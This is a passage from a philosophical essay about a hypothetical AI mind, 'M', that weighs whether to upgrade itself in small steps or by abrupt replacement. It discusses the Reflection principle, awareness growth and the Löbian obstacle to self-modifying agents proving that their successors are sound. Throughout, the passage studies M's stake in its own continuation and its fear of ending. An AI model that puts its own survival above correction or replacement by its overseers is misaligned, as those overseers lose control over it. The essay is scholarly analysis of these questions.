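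*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) adapts a similar case from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for an important discovery, but she knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. It seems wrong for her to give up her belief before any contrary evidence arrives. Briggs accepts that the scientist should become less confident now, provided she expects the coming evidence to be true and not misleading. M should likewise lower its credence in C if other minds gave it up for good reasons. If M knows only that they gave it up, widespread corruption may be the reason.

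M can also use Reflection to compare its possible later selves. Suppose M expects an average credence in C of 0.23 at the end of the small steps and of 0.05 after abrupt replacement. If M were certain that both paths were sound, its present credence would have to equal both averages, which is impossible. M must therefore suspect that at least one of the paths is corrupting, unless choosing a path would itself be evidence about C.

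### Ulysses, the drug and the forgotten dinner

As van Fraassen first stated it, Reflection applies even when someone expects their later judgement to be corrupted. Critics soon described cases in which obeying it would be, in David Christensen's words, "downright stupid". In the best-known case, Ulysses knows that steering towards the Sirens would be disastrous but expects to believe, once he hears them sing, that it will bring peace and happiness. Reflection would require him to believe this already. Instead, he has his crew tie him to the mast, which raises the separate question of when M should bind its later self.

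Christensen's example is a drug, LSQ, that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that they are about to take LSQ gives them no evidence that they can fly. An upgrade that sped up M's planning by reducing its fear of ending would be similar, because the later self would give C a low credence whether or not C was true.

William Talbott describes a case in which the later person's reasoning is undistorted but the evidence has been forgotten. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that in a year you will have forgotten tonight's dinner and will remember only that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1, which will be reasonable given what you remember then, but now you have the plate in front of you. M could be in a similar position if the upgrade discarded old records to save space. Its later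 self might reason far better than M and still be a worse guide to some questions, because it no longer had the evidence. Spohn treats Reflection as a principle about learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking counterpart for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting Reflection to changes of mind that the person now regards as reasonable. Van Fraassen preferred to keep the principle unchanged and argue that the examples don't violate it. In some of them, he says, the person will have no real opinions at the later time, because he will be dead or only repeating what a hypnotist has planted in him. M thinks there is a 90% chance that abrupt replacement would end M. If it did, the resulting mind's opinions would not be M's, so Reflection, oddly, would not apply to them, though M might still have good reason to trust them, as it might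 trust a well-informed stranger.

Where the person will still have opinions, van Fraassen appeals to integrity. He imagines scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and learn that their own diet will have it for the next five years. In his view, they should resolve to change their minds only for good reasons, and to discount any new sympathy for materialism that they can trace to their diet. They shouldn't simply predict that they will become materialists, as they might predict that their hair will turn grey. If the deficiency will also destroy their ability to keep this resolution, he thinks they will no longer have opinions of their own.

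M can make the same resolution, but its later self will have to carry it out. If the upgrade changes how M judges reasons, the later self may sincerely believe it has kept the resolution even if it has not. M therefore has to judge in advance whether it would still be able to tell good reasons from bad after the upgrade. This is true whether M restricts the principle, as Jeffrey does, or defends it, as van Fraassen does.

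### A principle with conditions

Briggs states the restriction more exactly using conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Under this rule, when you learn only that E is true, your new credence in A should equal your earlier credence in A on the supposition that E is true. For example, if you think a burglary is 30% likely supposing the dog barks, and you then hear it bark, your credence in a burglary should become 30%.

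Van Fraassen argued that anyone who learns by conditionalizing automatically satisfies Reflection. Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that van Fraassen confused the opinions someone might actually reach with the opinions they think they might reach. A person who will conditionalize may still suspect that they won't, and their present credence can then differ from the credence they expect to have later.

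Qualified Reflection, Briggs's principle, therefore requires someone to obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will conditionalize and that what they learn will be true. Briggs derives it from the axioms of probability and some idealising assumptions, such as that people know their present credences perfectly. Someone who expects to take LSQ does not meet these conditions, because the drug will either make them misjudge their evidence or convince them of false evidence. The spaghetti eater does not meet them either, because they will lose evidence and so will not conditionalize.

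Hardly anyone could be certain of both conditions, and M certainly could not. Briggs therefore adds a more general rule, called Distorted Reflection:

P0(A | Pt(A) = r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which you expect a later credence of r in A to exceed the support that your evidence will then give A. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of heads if he reports it. Even if he is guessing, he has an even chance of being right, so a report of heads has a 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 chance of being correct. You therefore expect your certainty to be overconfident by D = 0.05. On the supposition that you will become certain of heads, your present credence in heads should be 0.95.

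For M, D can be negative. On the assumptions that gave a 0.79 probability of corruption, M expects a later credence of 0.05 in C to be about 0.84 too low. M's present credence in C, supposing that it will come to find C absurd, is therefore about 0.89. Learning that it was going to reject C would hardly change M's opinion, because it would think that almost every later self with so low a credence had been corrupted.

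This is coherent, but a stubborn mind could defend any opinion in the same way. Distorted Reflection follows from the rules of probability and the definition of D, so it cannot help M decide how much to distrust its later self. M needs independent grounds for distrust, like those Ulysses has because Circe warned him what the song does to sailors. For example, M might discover that one of the small steps reduces fear even in minds that have heard no argument against being afraid.

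To keep its credence in C at 0.9, M has to expect its later self to make mistakes that mostly count against C. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's *Reflections on reflection* (1994), which defends a version of Reflection without relying on bets, describes an agent called Rational Joe. Joe knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he expects to overrate it as often as he underrates it. His expected errors cancel out, so he still obeys Reflection. Likewise, if M expects its later self to make mistakes about C equally in both directions, it should still lower its credence to 0.23.

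Briggs's conditions also fail in some cases where an upgrade might be an improvement. In one of Briggs's examples, an agnostic expects to become a believer in God if she studies at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. Briggs says she should ignore this forecast if she thinks the university would ruin her standards, but follow it if she thinks studying there would make her notice a kind of evidence she has been missing. But Briggs admits that the account cannot cover an education that gives her good reason to question conditionalization itself.

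M may hope that an upgrade will teach it to weigh evidence better. But Qualified Reflection applies only if M is certain that its later self will respond to each piece of evidence as M now thinks it should. Such an upgrade would break this condition, even if it were sound, and Qualified Reflection would then require nothing of M.

### Whether M and its later self have to agree

Christensen also had a more basic objection to betting arguments that involve bets over time. A sure loss from bets made all at once shows that a person's beliefs at that moment conflict, but a sure loss from bets made at different times shows only that their earlier and later beliefs conflict, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Suppose two sisters share a bank account and disagree about a horse race. A bookmaker could make sure the account lost money by betting with each of them, but neither would be irrational.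 The comparison fits M well, because M and its later self may be two individuals.

Briggs replies that people could not reason or make plans unless their beliefs at different times fitted together better than two strangers' beliefs do. This requirement must leave people free to change their minds, but it should rule out ways of revising beliefs that make no sense by their present standards. Briggs thinks conditionalization meets both conditions, and therefore accepts the betting argument for it but rejects the one for unqualified Reflection.

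The two arguments look almost identical, but Briggs distinguishes them by holding a person's bets fixed and asking whether the person would still lose money if their opinions had been different. Someone who breaks conditionalization would lose in every such situation, which shows that they are incoherent. If someone merely violates Reflection, the same bets could make them money in situations where their later opinion is different. Briggs concludes that this person has only self-doubt, a suspicion that they are or will become incoherent, which can be reasonable. For example, it would be incoherent to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, but you could reasonably suspect that some of your beliefs contradict each other.

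Anna Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that Briggs's test fails. Suppose the spaghetti eater, who now only suspects that she will forget her dinner, will know a year from now what her credence is, perhaps because someone will offer her a bet on it. Her later credence then becomes part of her evidence, and the test covers only situations in which her evidence is true. She therefore loses money on the bets in all of those situations, and the test counts her as incoherent merely because she will know her own credence. Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for Reflection and conditionalization either both succeed or both fail.

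Philosophers have not settled whether to defer now to what one expects to believe later. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Michael Rescorla notes that diachronic Dutch book arguments are controversial partly because they seem to prove too much. Van Fraassen continued the exchange in *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), which discusses Rescorla's study of agents who may not know their own opinions perfectly.

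M doesn't have to wait for the outcome. The calculation that gave 0.79 used only M's current credences about C, the upgrade and what its later self will think. Christensen's objection concerns conflicts between credences held at different times, so it doesn't undermine the calculation. M only has to treat a sound later self as an expert, meaning that M would adopt that self's credence in C if it knew it. M would have reason to do the same for a stranger who had all of its evidence and reasoned better, so the argument works whether or not M would survive the upgrade.

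M can hardly defend C against its later self by arguing that, because nobody can check opinions about survival against results, better thinking doesn't improve them. M arrived at C by thinking, so if thought is no guide to the truth about survival, M has lost its own grounds for a credence of 0.9.

### Thinking longer is not learning

Another difficulty is that extra intelligence doesn't fit the Bayesian model of learning, which assumes logical omniscience. The axioms of probability give every necessary truth a credence of 1, so anyone who obeys them is already certain of whatever their evidence entails. Making such an agent more intelligent without giving it new evidence would not change any of its opinions.

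M differs from the reasoner in the model. Suppose M cannot yet work out, from its descriptions of itself and of the replacement procedure, whether the links among its memories would survive, and has a credence of 0.6 that they would. The axioms require this credence to be 0 or 1 already. If the later self completes the calculation, it will have learned nothing in the model's sense, though it may have changed its mind completely.

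Mahtani gives a smaller example. A woman is watching a chess game, and a highly reliable chess master tells her that one player can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules, so she has all the information she needs to work out which player it is. She runs through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but she isn't quite certain that she has reasoned correctly. Mahtani thinks it would be unreasonable to call her incoherent. If she is coherent, the model's standard is too strict for people, and for M.

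M therefore cannot meet the conditions of Qualified Reflection if it expects to think further about evidence it already has, because its present credences about what that evidence supports are the opinions it hopes to correct. The proof that its average later credence must equal its present one then no longer applies.

Reflection still seems right in simple cases of this kind. Before calculating the trillionth decimal digit of π, M might have a credence of 0.5 that it is even. If M became 90% sure that a correct calculation would show the digit to be even, it would be absurd to stay at 0.5. M would trust the calculation as people trust a calculator, because the method has given correct answers to problems they could check.

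An argument about C is harder to trust in advance. M cannot evaluate an argument it has not thought of, so it can expect to be convinced without knowing whether the argument will be good. Greater intelligence might make the later self better at finding sound arguments, but also better at inventing persuasive ones for a conclusion it already favoured. M would then be like someone who expects to talk to Persi and cannot tell when he is guessing.

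Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, is a step towards a theory of learning by thought. It is also relevant to what M can prove about its successor. But even with such a theory, M could compare its credence in C with its later self's only if both could consider the same claim. If the later self had given up the concepts M uses to state C, it might have no credence in C at all.

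## When the later self has concepts the present self lacks

Reflection requires M to average over its later credences in a claim, which it can do only if it can state the claim. If M's later self has new concepts, it will have opinions about many claims that M cannot state, and M cannot apply Reflection to them.

M can state C, however, and it may be able to predict its later credence in C without predicting the ideas that will change its mind. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for this situation called Awareness Reflection. If you predict that your awareness will grow and that you will change in no other way, your present credence in any claim you can already state should equal the average credence you expect to have in it later. In their example, you have a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow will be sunny, 0.4 that it will be cloudy, and 0.2 that there will be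 some weather you have not thought of. You expect that once you think of it, your credences in sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, and you consider these equally likely. The average is still 0.4 for each, so you satisfy the principle. If the average were different, a bookmaker could offer you a series of losing bets like the one van Fraassen described.

M's forecast of 0.23 can therefore conflict with its credence of 0.9 even if the later self changes its mind because of new concepts. But like Briggs's version of Reflection, the principle applies only if M is certain that nothing will interfere with its judgement. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that an experience may interfere if it fundamentally changes someone's system of belief. An upgrade large enough to supply radically new concepts could easily be such an experience. The principle also assumes that C will still be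 the same claim for the later self, which is doubtful if that self thinks about persons in a new way.

### Refinement and expansion

Suppose M hears that another mind turned down an upgrade. M assumes the mind had one main reason, and gives a credence of 0.6 to fear and 0.4 to expense. M then realizes that the mind might have feared either ending or becoming something it would now dislike. This is awareness growth by refinement, in which an old possibility divides into several. M might split its 0.6 into 0.45 for the fear of ending and 0.15 for the other fear, and leave expense at 0.4.

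Alternatively, it might occur to M that a law forbade the upgrade. This is awareness growth by expansion, which adds a possibility that the old list left out. M's credences in fear and expense already add up to 1, so it must lower at least one of them to give the law any credence. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses bets to show what is wrong with leaving them unchanged. With its old credences, M would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the reason was fear, and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it was expense. If M bought both, it would break even if the reason was fear or expense and lose $100 if it was the law.

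### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called Reverse Bayesianism. Let P stand for a mind's credences before its awareness grows and P+ for its credences afterwards. If A and B are simple, incompatible claims that the mind could already state, and it gave both some credence, then

P+(A) / P+(B) = P(A) / P(B).

M considered fear one and a half times as likely as expense. If it now gives the law a credence of 0.2, it must divide the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio, giving 0.48 to fear and 0.32 to expense. If M instead only divides fear into two possibilities, the old list still covers every case, so M can keep the ratio only by leaving fear at 0.6 in total and expense at 0.4. The rule does not determine how much credence M should give the law, or how M should divide the 0.6 between the two fears.

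Reverse Bayesianism adds new possibilities and keeps the ratios among the old ones, much as conditionalization removes possibilities and keeps the ratios among those that are left. Keeping the ratios seems right here, because merely thinking of a law gives M no reason to change its mind about how much more likely fear is than expense. If M later learned that there was no such law, conditionalization would take it back to 0.6 and 0.4.

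Some new ideas do change old comparisons, though. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late. This person concludes that the two are having an affair, until another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities has changed. Refinement can have the same effect. A cinemagoer doesn't know whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than it did before.

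A defender of the rule could split each of these stories into two steps: first the new possibility arrives, leaving all the ratios unchanged, and then an ordinary change of mind follows. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning with nothing to explain it.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a counterexample that is harder to repair. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Under Reverse Bayesianism, "the landlord" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, at 0.5 each. "The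 landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equally likely, so Bob gets 0.5 and the other tenant gets 0.

It seems more sensible to lower your credences in the landlord and Bob equally, perhaps to 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for the other tenant. But Mahtani compares this with tossing a fair coin that you believe always has a lion on its tails side. Your credences are 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. You should keep heads and tails at 0.5 and lower only your credence in a lion to make room for Stonehenge. Your initial credences had the same structure in both cases, so a rule based only on those credences cannot give the right answer in both.

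Steele and Stefánsson had suggested applying the rule only when the new possibility is not evidence about how probable the two old claims are relative to each other. Mahtani shows that this restriction works in the tenants example but not in the coin example. The restricted rule would keep heads and the lion equally probable, so heads would fall below 0.5 merely because some coins have a different picture on the back. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson present a restricted rule only as a description of cases in which the ratios happen to stay the same. They conclude that there is no general rule for revising credences when awareness grows.

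Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes even towards possibilities that have never occurred to them. Finding another tenant in the flat will hardly surprise you if this is your first visit and the place looks shared, but it will astonish you if you have stayed there many times and Bob has never mentioned anyone else. These attitudes could determine how much credence the new possibility gets and which other possibilities lose credence to it. But Mahtani does not try to apply this explanation to radically new concepts, which M has most reason to worry about.

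In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that standard Bayesian theory can handle all these cases by treating them as refinement. On this view, a mind always has some credence in a catch-all, the claim that the truth lies outside everything it has considered. Thinking of a new possibility divides the catch-all, and growing in awareness means getting better at telling possibilities apart.

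De Canson counts Joe Roussos among the defenders of Reverse Bayesianism, and reports that Roussos, Mahtani and Pettigrew all think its success depends on how one represents the growth in awareness. In the tenants example, either "the landlord or Bob" or "the landlord or a tenant" would have correctly described your original opinions. Discovering the other tenant adds an entry to the first list but divides an existing entry in the second.

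### How little the usual arguments require

Pettigrew examined what six arguments for conditionalization imply for someone who becomes aware of new possibilities but gains no new evidence. All six support the same response to new evidence, but they support different responses to new awareness, and most of them require very little in that case.

According to two of the arguments, a mind should choose in advance whichever plan for responding to evidence it expects to work best. M cannot make such a plan for new ideas, because any idea it included would already have occurred to it. Even if somebody else wrote the plan, M could not calculate how well it would work, because M would have no credences about which ideas were coming. These arguments therefore place no limit on M's new credences.

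Another two require a mind's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences its plan might lead to. Suppose your credence that your friend Jan is on the left is 1/2. You could plan to lower it to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. Neither change makes sense, but the two new credences average to 1/2, so the plan meets the requirement. Pettigrew points out that you can make any response look acceptable by imagining an opposite response that balances it.

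The last two arguments use a mind's old credences to evaluate its possible new ones. If the mind discovers that one possibility is really several, they require it to keep its old credences exactly, though they require nothing definite if it discovers an entirely new possibility. Pettigrew thinks the requirement to keep old credences is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics, and have a credence of 1/3 that she is a liberal, 1/3 that she is a centrist and 1/3 that she is a conservative. You then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four possibilities, as you would have done from the beginning if you had known about them all. This raises your credence that she is a liberal to 1/2.

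These last arguments also assume that your old credences still have authority for you. Pettigrew argues that a new possibility can remove that authority, because you may realise that you formed those credences using an incomplete list of possibilities. New evidence does so less often, since people have usually considered that they might receive it. A new possibility also tends to undermine only some of your credences. A new political category might unsettle your opinions about Jan's politics but not about what you had for breakfast. Similarly, a new concept of a mind might unsettle C without affecting M's belief that the replacement takes four hours.

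This makes a corrupting upgrade harder to detect. M can check whether a later self that has only learned new facts revised its credences by conditionalizing on them, but M has no comparable test if the later self has also gained new concepts.

### Something M has not thought of

M can at least make room for its ignorance by reserving some credence for a catch-all. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.1 to the claim that abrupt replacement would have some result it has not thought of, which neither "M ends" nor "M survives" describes. If it keeps the ratio between those two at nine to one, it now has a credence of 0.81 that it would end and 0.09 that it would survive. As before, M values ending at 0, a replacement it survives at 50, and staying as it is at 10. If v is the value of the unforeseen result, the expected value of replacement is

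0.81 × 0 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.1 × v = 4.5 + 0.1v.

Replacement is then better than staying only if v exceeds 55. A result to which M gives a credence of just 0.1 could therefore determine whether replacement is better, though M has no idea what the result is.

A catch-all can explain why caution may be reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker considering whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She prefers to go ahead given any of the outcomes she can list, but she decides against it because it might go wrong in ways she cannot list. Her decision is consistent with maximising expected value if she thinks the unlisted outcomes are bad enough. An observer who knew her other preferences could work out roughly how bad she thinks they are. But this inference doesn't help M, which has not yet chosen and wants to know what v ought to be.

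Choosing the probability is also difficult. Several philosophers whom de Canson quotes see no principled way to choose it, although de Canson considers the objection unfounded. Steele and Stefánsson have doubted whether a mind can understand a catch-all covering every remaining possibility, since the mind would need some grasp of the complete set to know what remained. Their book allows a narrower version, which stands only for possibilities that the mind suspects it is missing and may later be able to describe.

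M might estimate both the probability and the value from experience. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest a version of Murphy's law, on which unexpected events are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, prefer to compare a decision with others of the same type. For example, you might have found that changing careers brings some moderately good surprises and some moderately bad ones. If M improves itself in small steps, it can record how often the results surprised it and whether it welcomed them. It can't keep such a record for abrupt replacement, and if C is true, it can't learn from other minds that tried it, because they did not survive.

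A catch-all also covers only possibilities M has left off its list. But M may suspect that everything on the list is too coarse, because some property it cannot name divides both "M ends" and "M survives" into finer cases. Steele and Stefánsson concede that nobody could then use M's preferences to infer the value of what it is missing, because the list would contain no fully described outcome for comparison.

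### Choices that will change what one can think about

In their 2022 paper, Steele and Stefánsson use these ideas to analyse what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which she thinks nobody can evaluate properly in advance. They argue that ordinary uncertainty about which of several possible experiences one will have doesn't capture what is unusual about these choices. A prospective parent may not know what the possible experiences are. Discovering a kind of tiredness she had never imagined, in which she can still function reasonably well, would be an expansion. Discovering that her enjoyment of other people's company depends on how sociable her child is would be a refinement.

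Steele and Stefánsson deny that this makes rational choice impossible. They suggest asking how someone exactly like you, but more aware, would value each outcome. If you don't know the answer, you can average over the possible answers:

v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ) × vᵢ(o).

Here v(o) is the value you should now give to an outcome o, each vᵢ is a way your more aware self might value outcomes, and P(vᵢ) is your credence that it will value them that way. Suppose M thinks a more aware M would be equally likely to value the unforeseen result of replacement at 80 or at −20. M should then value it at 30, which is below the 55 needed to make replacement worthwhile. M can do this calculation without knowing what the result is, but it must measure its later values on the same scale as its present ones and expect its credences in the outcomes to stay the same.

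Steele and Stefánsson therefore think people can still plan rationally when they expect to gain new concepts. But their principle requires deference only to a later self whose awareness has grown and who has not otherwise changed for the worse, and they accept that it may rarely apply. If parenthood will also change someone's fundamental values, she may regard her later self as more enlightened, in which case she has good reason to defer, or as an entirely different self, to whom she owes no deference. They advise her to consider only the enlightened versions of her future self, and think she must have at least a little confidence that she could become one.

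This advice is hard to follow because M has to imagine a mind that has M's present beliefs and preferences but also understands the new concepts. Such a mind would be impossible if understanding the concepts took far more intelligence and that much intelligence also changed M's preferences. The small steps make the advice easier to apply, because each may add only a few concepts and leave most of M's preferences unchanged. M can then learn from each step what a slightly more aware M thinks.

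### What new concepts could do to C

If M realises that abrupt replacement might merge it with another mind, a possibility it had never considered, it might give merging a credence of 0.2. Mahtani's examples show that M's old credences of 0.9 in ending and 0.1 in surviving do not determine how it should revise them. If M would always have counted merging as a way of ending, then merging is like Stonehenge, a new variety of something already on the list. M's credence in C can then stay at 0.9, with 0.2 of that assigned to merging. If merging is neither ending nor surviving, M might take the 0.2 from both in proportion, which would lower its credence in C to 0.72. M has to work out what it meant by "end" before it can tell which response is right.

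The concept of "me" could cause more trouble. Suppose the later self has three concepts in its place: a continuous run of thought, a store of memories and projects, and a characteristic way of judging. Suppose it is also certain that abrupt replacement would stop the run of thought and preserve the other two. It can then say whether each of the three would survive, but M asked a single question about "me".

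If by "me" M meant the run of thought, C is true, and the later self has found a more exact way to put it. If M meant the memories or the projects, C is false. But M may not have meant any one of the three in particular, because they had always gone together in its experience and it had never needed to choose among them. In that case, there may be no fact about which reading is correct.

The fact that one of the three would end is not a reason for M to set its credence in C to 1/3. Pettigrew's example allowed someone to spread their credence evenly over rival possibilities when they had no information about which was true. These three are not rivals, since M has all of them at once. For the same reason, dividing "me" is not a refinement in the technical sense. A refinement divides the ways the world might be, but the later self may have no doubt about how the world is and still find that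 M's question was ambiguous.

The models of awareness growth do not cover this case well. Steele and Stefánsson represent growth by adding claims to those a mind could already state, and they treat an old claim as the same claim afterwards. In their view, a hypothesis about the speed of light remained the same hypothesis after physicists heard of relativity. That is reasonable when one later claim is the obvious continuation of the earlier one. But C would have three continuations with different truth values. M might find that identity was not what it cared about, as Derek Parfit argued about people.

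### False judgements and abandoned terms

If the later self decides that C is false, it will believe that M would have survived the replacement. If it instead abandons the terms "me" and "end", it will reject both C and the claim that M would have survived. Modern chemists similarly reject both the claim that a heated metal loses phlogiston and the claim that it keeps its phlogiston.

If C is false, a bet on C loses and a bet on M's survival wins. If C's terms turn out to fit nothing, a sensible referee will cancel both bets and return the money. Suppose M thinks there is a 0.3 chance that C's terms are defective in this way, and has a credence of 0.9 in C if they are not. It should then have a credence of 0.63 that C is true, 0.07 that it would survive, and 0.3 that neither description applies. Its credence that C is not true is 0.37, but only 0.07 of that is credence in its own survival.

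M should therefore be careful about what it infers from the histories of other minds. It forecast a 0.8 probability that its later self would find C absurd, and treated this as a later credence of 0.05. That treatment is right if the other minds came to believe that they would have survived. If they instead came to think the question absurd, they had no credence in C for M to average. Their example might still lower M's credence in C, as evidence that C's terms are defective, but it would not assure M that it would survive.

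A mind may also lose a concept without having found anything wrong with it, because an upgrade deleted the concept or the mind no longer has a use for it. Chemists, by contrast, can explain what believers in phlogiston observed when they heated metals, and why their theory seemed to account for it. M could ask for a similar explanation before treating the loss of C as an advance. It could also write down now what it fears losing, such as its run of thought, memories, projects and attachments, and how much it values each. Even a later self with no use for the word "me" might then recognise that the replacement would destroy something on the list.

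## Whether a mind can prove that its successor will reason correctly

M cannot check a later self's opinions just by comparing credences if that self has new concepts. Before the upgrade, M could try to prove that the mind it is about to create will reason correctly. In 2013 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out what this would require in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Later researchers call the agent that results from a self-modification the successor.

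M cannot foresee everything its successor will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want M to decide whether to approve a successor by reasoning in general terms about how it thinks. For example, M may know that the successor will act only after proving that the action achieves a certain goal, without knowing which actions it will choose. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set the same task in a 2015 technical report. According to MIRI's summary, they doubt that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs, but consider proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

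### Löb's theorem

Suppose M reasons within a formal system, S, a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose also that S includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers, so S can express claims about what S itself proves.

M wants to prove, for every statement A, that if S proves A, then A is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system can prove this only for the statements it can already prove. For example, if S cannot prove that the replacement procedure preserves the links among M's memories, it also cannot prove that a proof of this in S would be correct.

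Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose S proves "If S proves A, then A", and let L be the sentence "If S proves L, then A".

1. If S proves L, it can also confirm that it has proved L. Putting these together, it proves A.
2. S can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "If S proves L, then S proves A".
3. Combining this with the supposition, S proves "If S proves L, then A".
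4. But that sentence is L. S has therefore proved L, and by step 1 it also proves A.

The argument works for any statement A, so if S could prove that it was right about everything it proved, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. When A is 0 = 1, the claim "if S proves A, then A is true" is equivalent to the claim that S is consistent. The theorem therefore also implies Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

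M may still be right to trust S, but it cannot derive that trust from S. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver illustrates the problem with a machine that acts only on what it has proved. The machine builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that its assistant reasons exactly as it does, but it has learned only that A is provable, so it must fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The machine can have the same problem with its own reasoning. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for it ever to write down.

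### Why the chain of successors runs out

Suppose M acts only if S proves that the action will achieve M's goal, and the proposed successor will follow the same rule. M then knows that the successor will take only actions that S proves will achieve the goal. To conclude that those actions will achieve it, M must also prove that what S proves about them is true, for every action the successor might choose. Löb's theorem rules this out.

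M can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor uses. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. If M uses S₁₀, it can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. Each successor may be faster and better at finding proofs than the mind before it, but it accepts fewer assumptions. After ten upgrades the successor uses S₀, which has none of the added assumptions, so it cannot approve another.

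Starting at a higher level allows more upgrades, but still only finitely many. This holds even if M uses a system that can prove every level in the series reliable, because M's first successor would have to use one particular level, and only finitely many upgrades could follow.

Whether this matters depends on how many upgrades M wants. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that ten improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency more than thirteenfold. He thinks a mind might need only tens of large changes before its early work was obsolete, which a hierarchy with a few dozen levels could accommodate. But M liked small steps because it could undo them, and small steps use up the levels quickly. If each step made M 1% faster, M would need 70 of them to double its speed.

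### Acting on what is assertible

A simple repair would let M act when it has proved that A is provable, as well as when it has proved A. Weaver shows that this works in the assistant's case but fails in others. For example, M might prove "Either A is true or A is provable". Either ought to be enough, but M cannot tell which one holds, so neither the original rule nor the repaired one lets it act.

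A second case involves claims about all numbers. M may be able to prove that every instance of such a claim is provable, yet be unable to conclude that the claim holds for all numbers. One example is the claim that a given number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. If the number doesn't code such a proof, a finite check will confirm this. If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number doesn't code such a proof. So M can prove that every instance is provable. If M could then conclude that every instance is true, it would have proved that S is consistent, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

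Weaver's solution adds the notion of assertibility to S. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In the enlarged system, M can infer "A is assertible" from A, but no general principle lets it infer A from "A is assertible". Accepting such a principle would mean endorsing every proof, including proofs that relied on the principle itself. The system also drops the assumption that every statement is either assertible or not. With these restrictions, it proves that all its own theorems are assertible. To handle the cases above, M then needs only a rule that it may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A.

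The drawback is that M must act on the claim that A is assertible, although it has no general way to derive A from this claim. The new rule for acting supplies the trust that S could not, but M has to adopt the rule without a proof that it is safe. Weaver does prove, from outside the system, that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. If M added to arithmetic the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, the result would still be consistent, but Weaver's method would let M prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

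Creating a successor that acts for itself is harder, because M must approve all the successor's future judgements together. Weaver suggests avoiding this difficulty by letting the successor think but not act. M could treat the more intelligent mind as an adviser, or forbid an upgrade from rewriting the part that controls action.

For a successor that must be free to act, Weaver offers a stranger construction. M may act if it can prove that the action makes it assertible that it is assertible that ... the goal will come about, with "assertible" repeated k₁ times. Its successor must meet the same standard with k₂ repetitions, one fewer than k₁, and the next successor with k₃, one fewer again. Each standard looks slightly stricter than the one before, so each agent can approve the next. Weaver treats k₁, k₂ and the rest as symbols without definite values, and assumes only that each is one more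 than the next. If they were ordinary whole numbers, they would eventually reach zero. He suggests thinking of k₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

This permits an endless series of successors only because it weakens what M has to prove about the goal, and nobody can state by how much. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also constructed endless series in which no agent's deductive power fell below a set level. Weaver calls their constructions clever but thinks they have a similar nonstandard flavour, which he suspects is unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

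### Settling for probability

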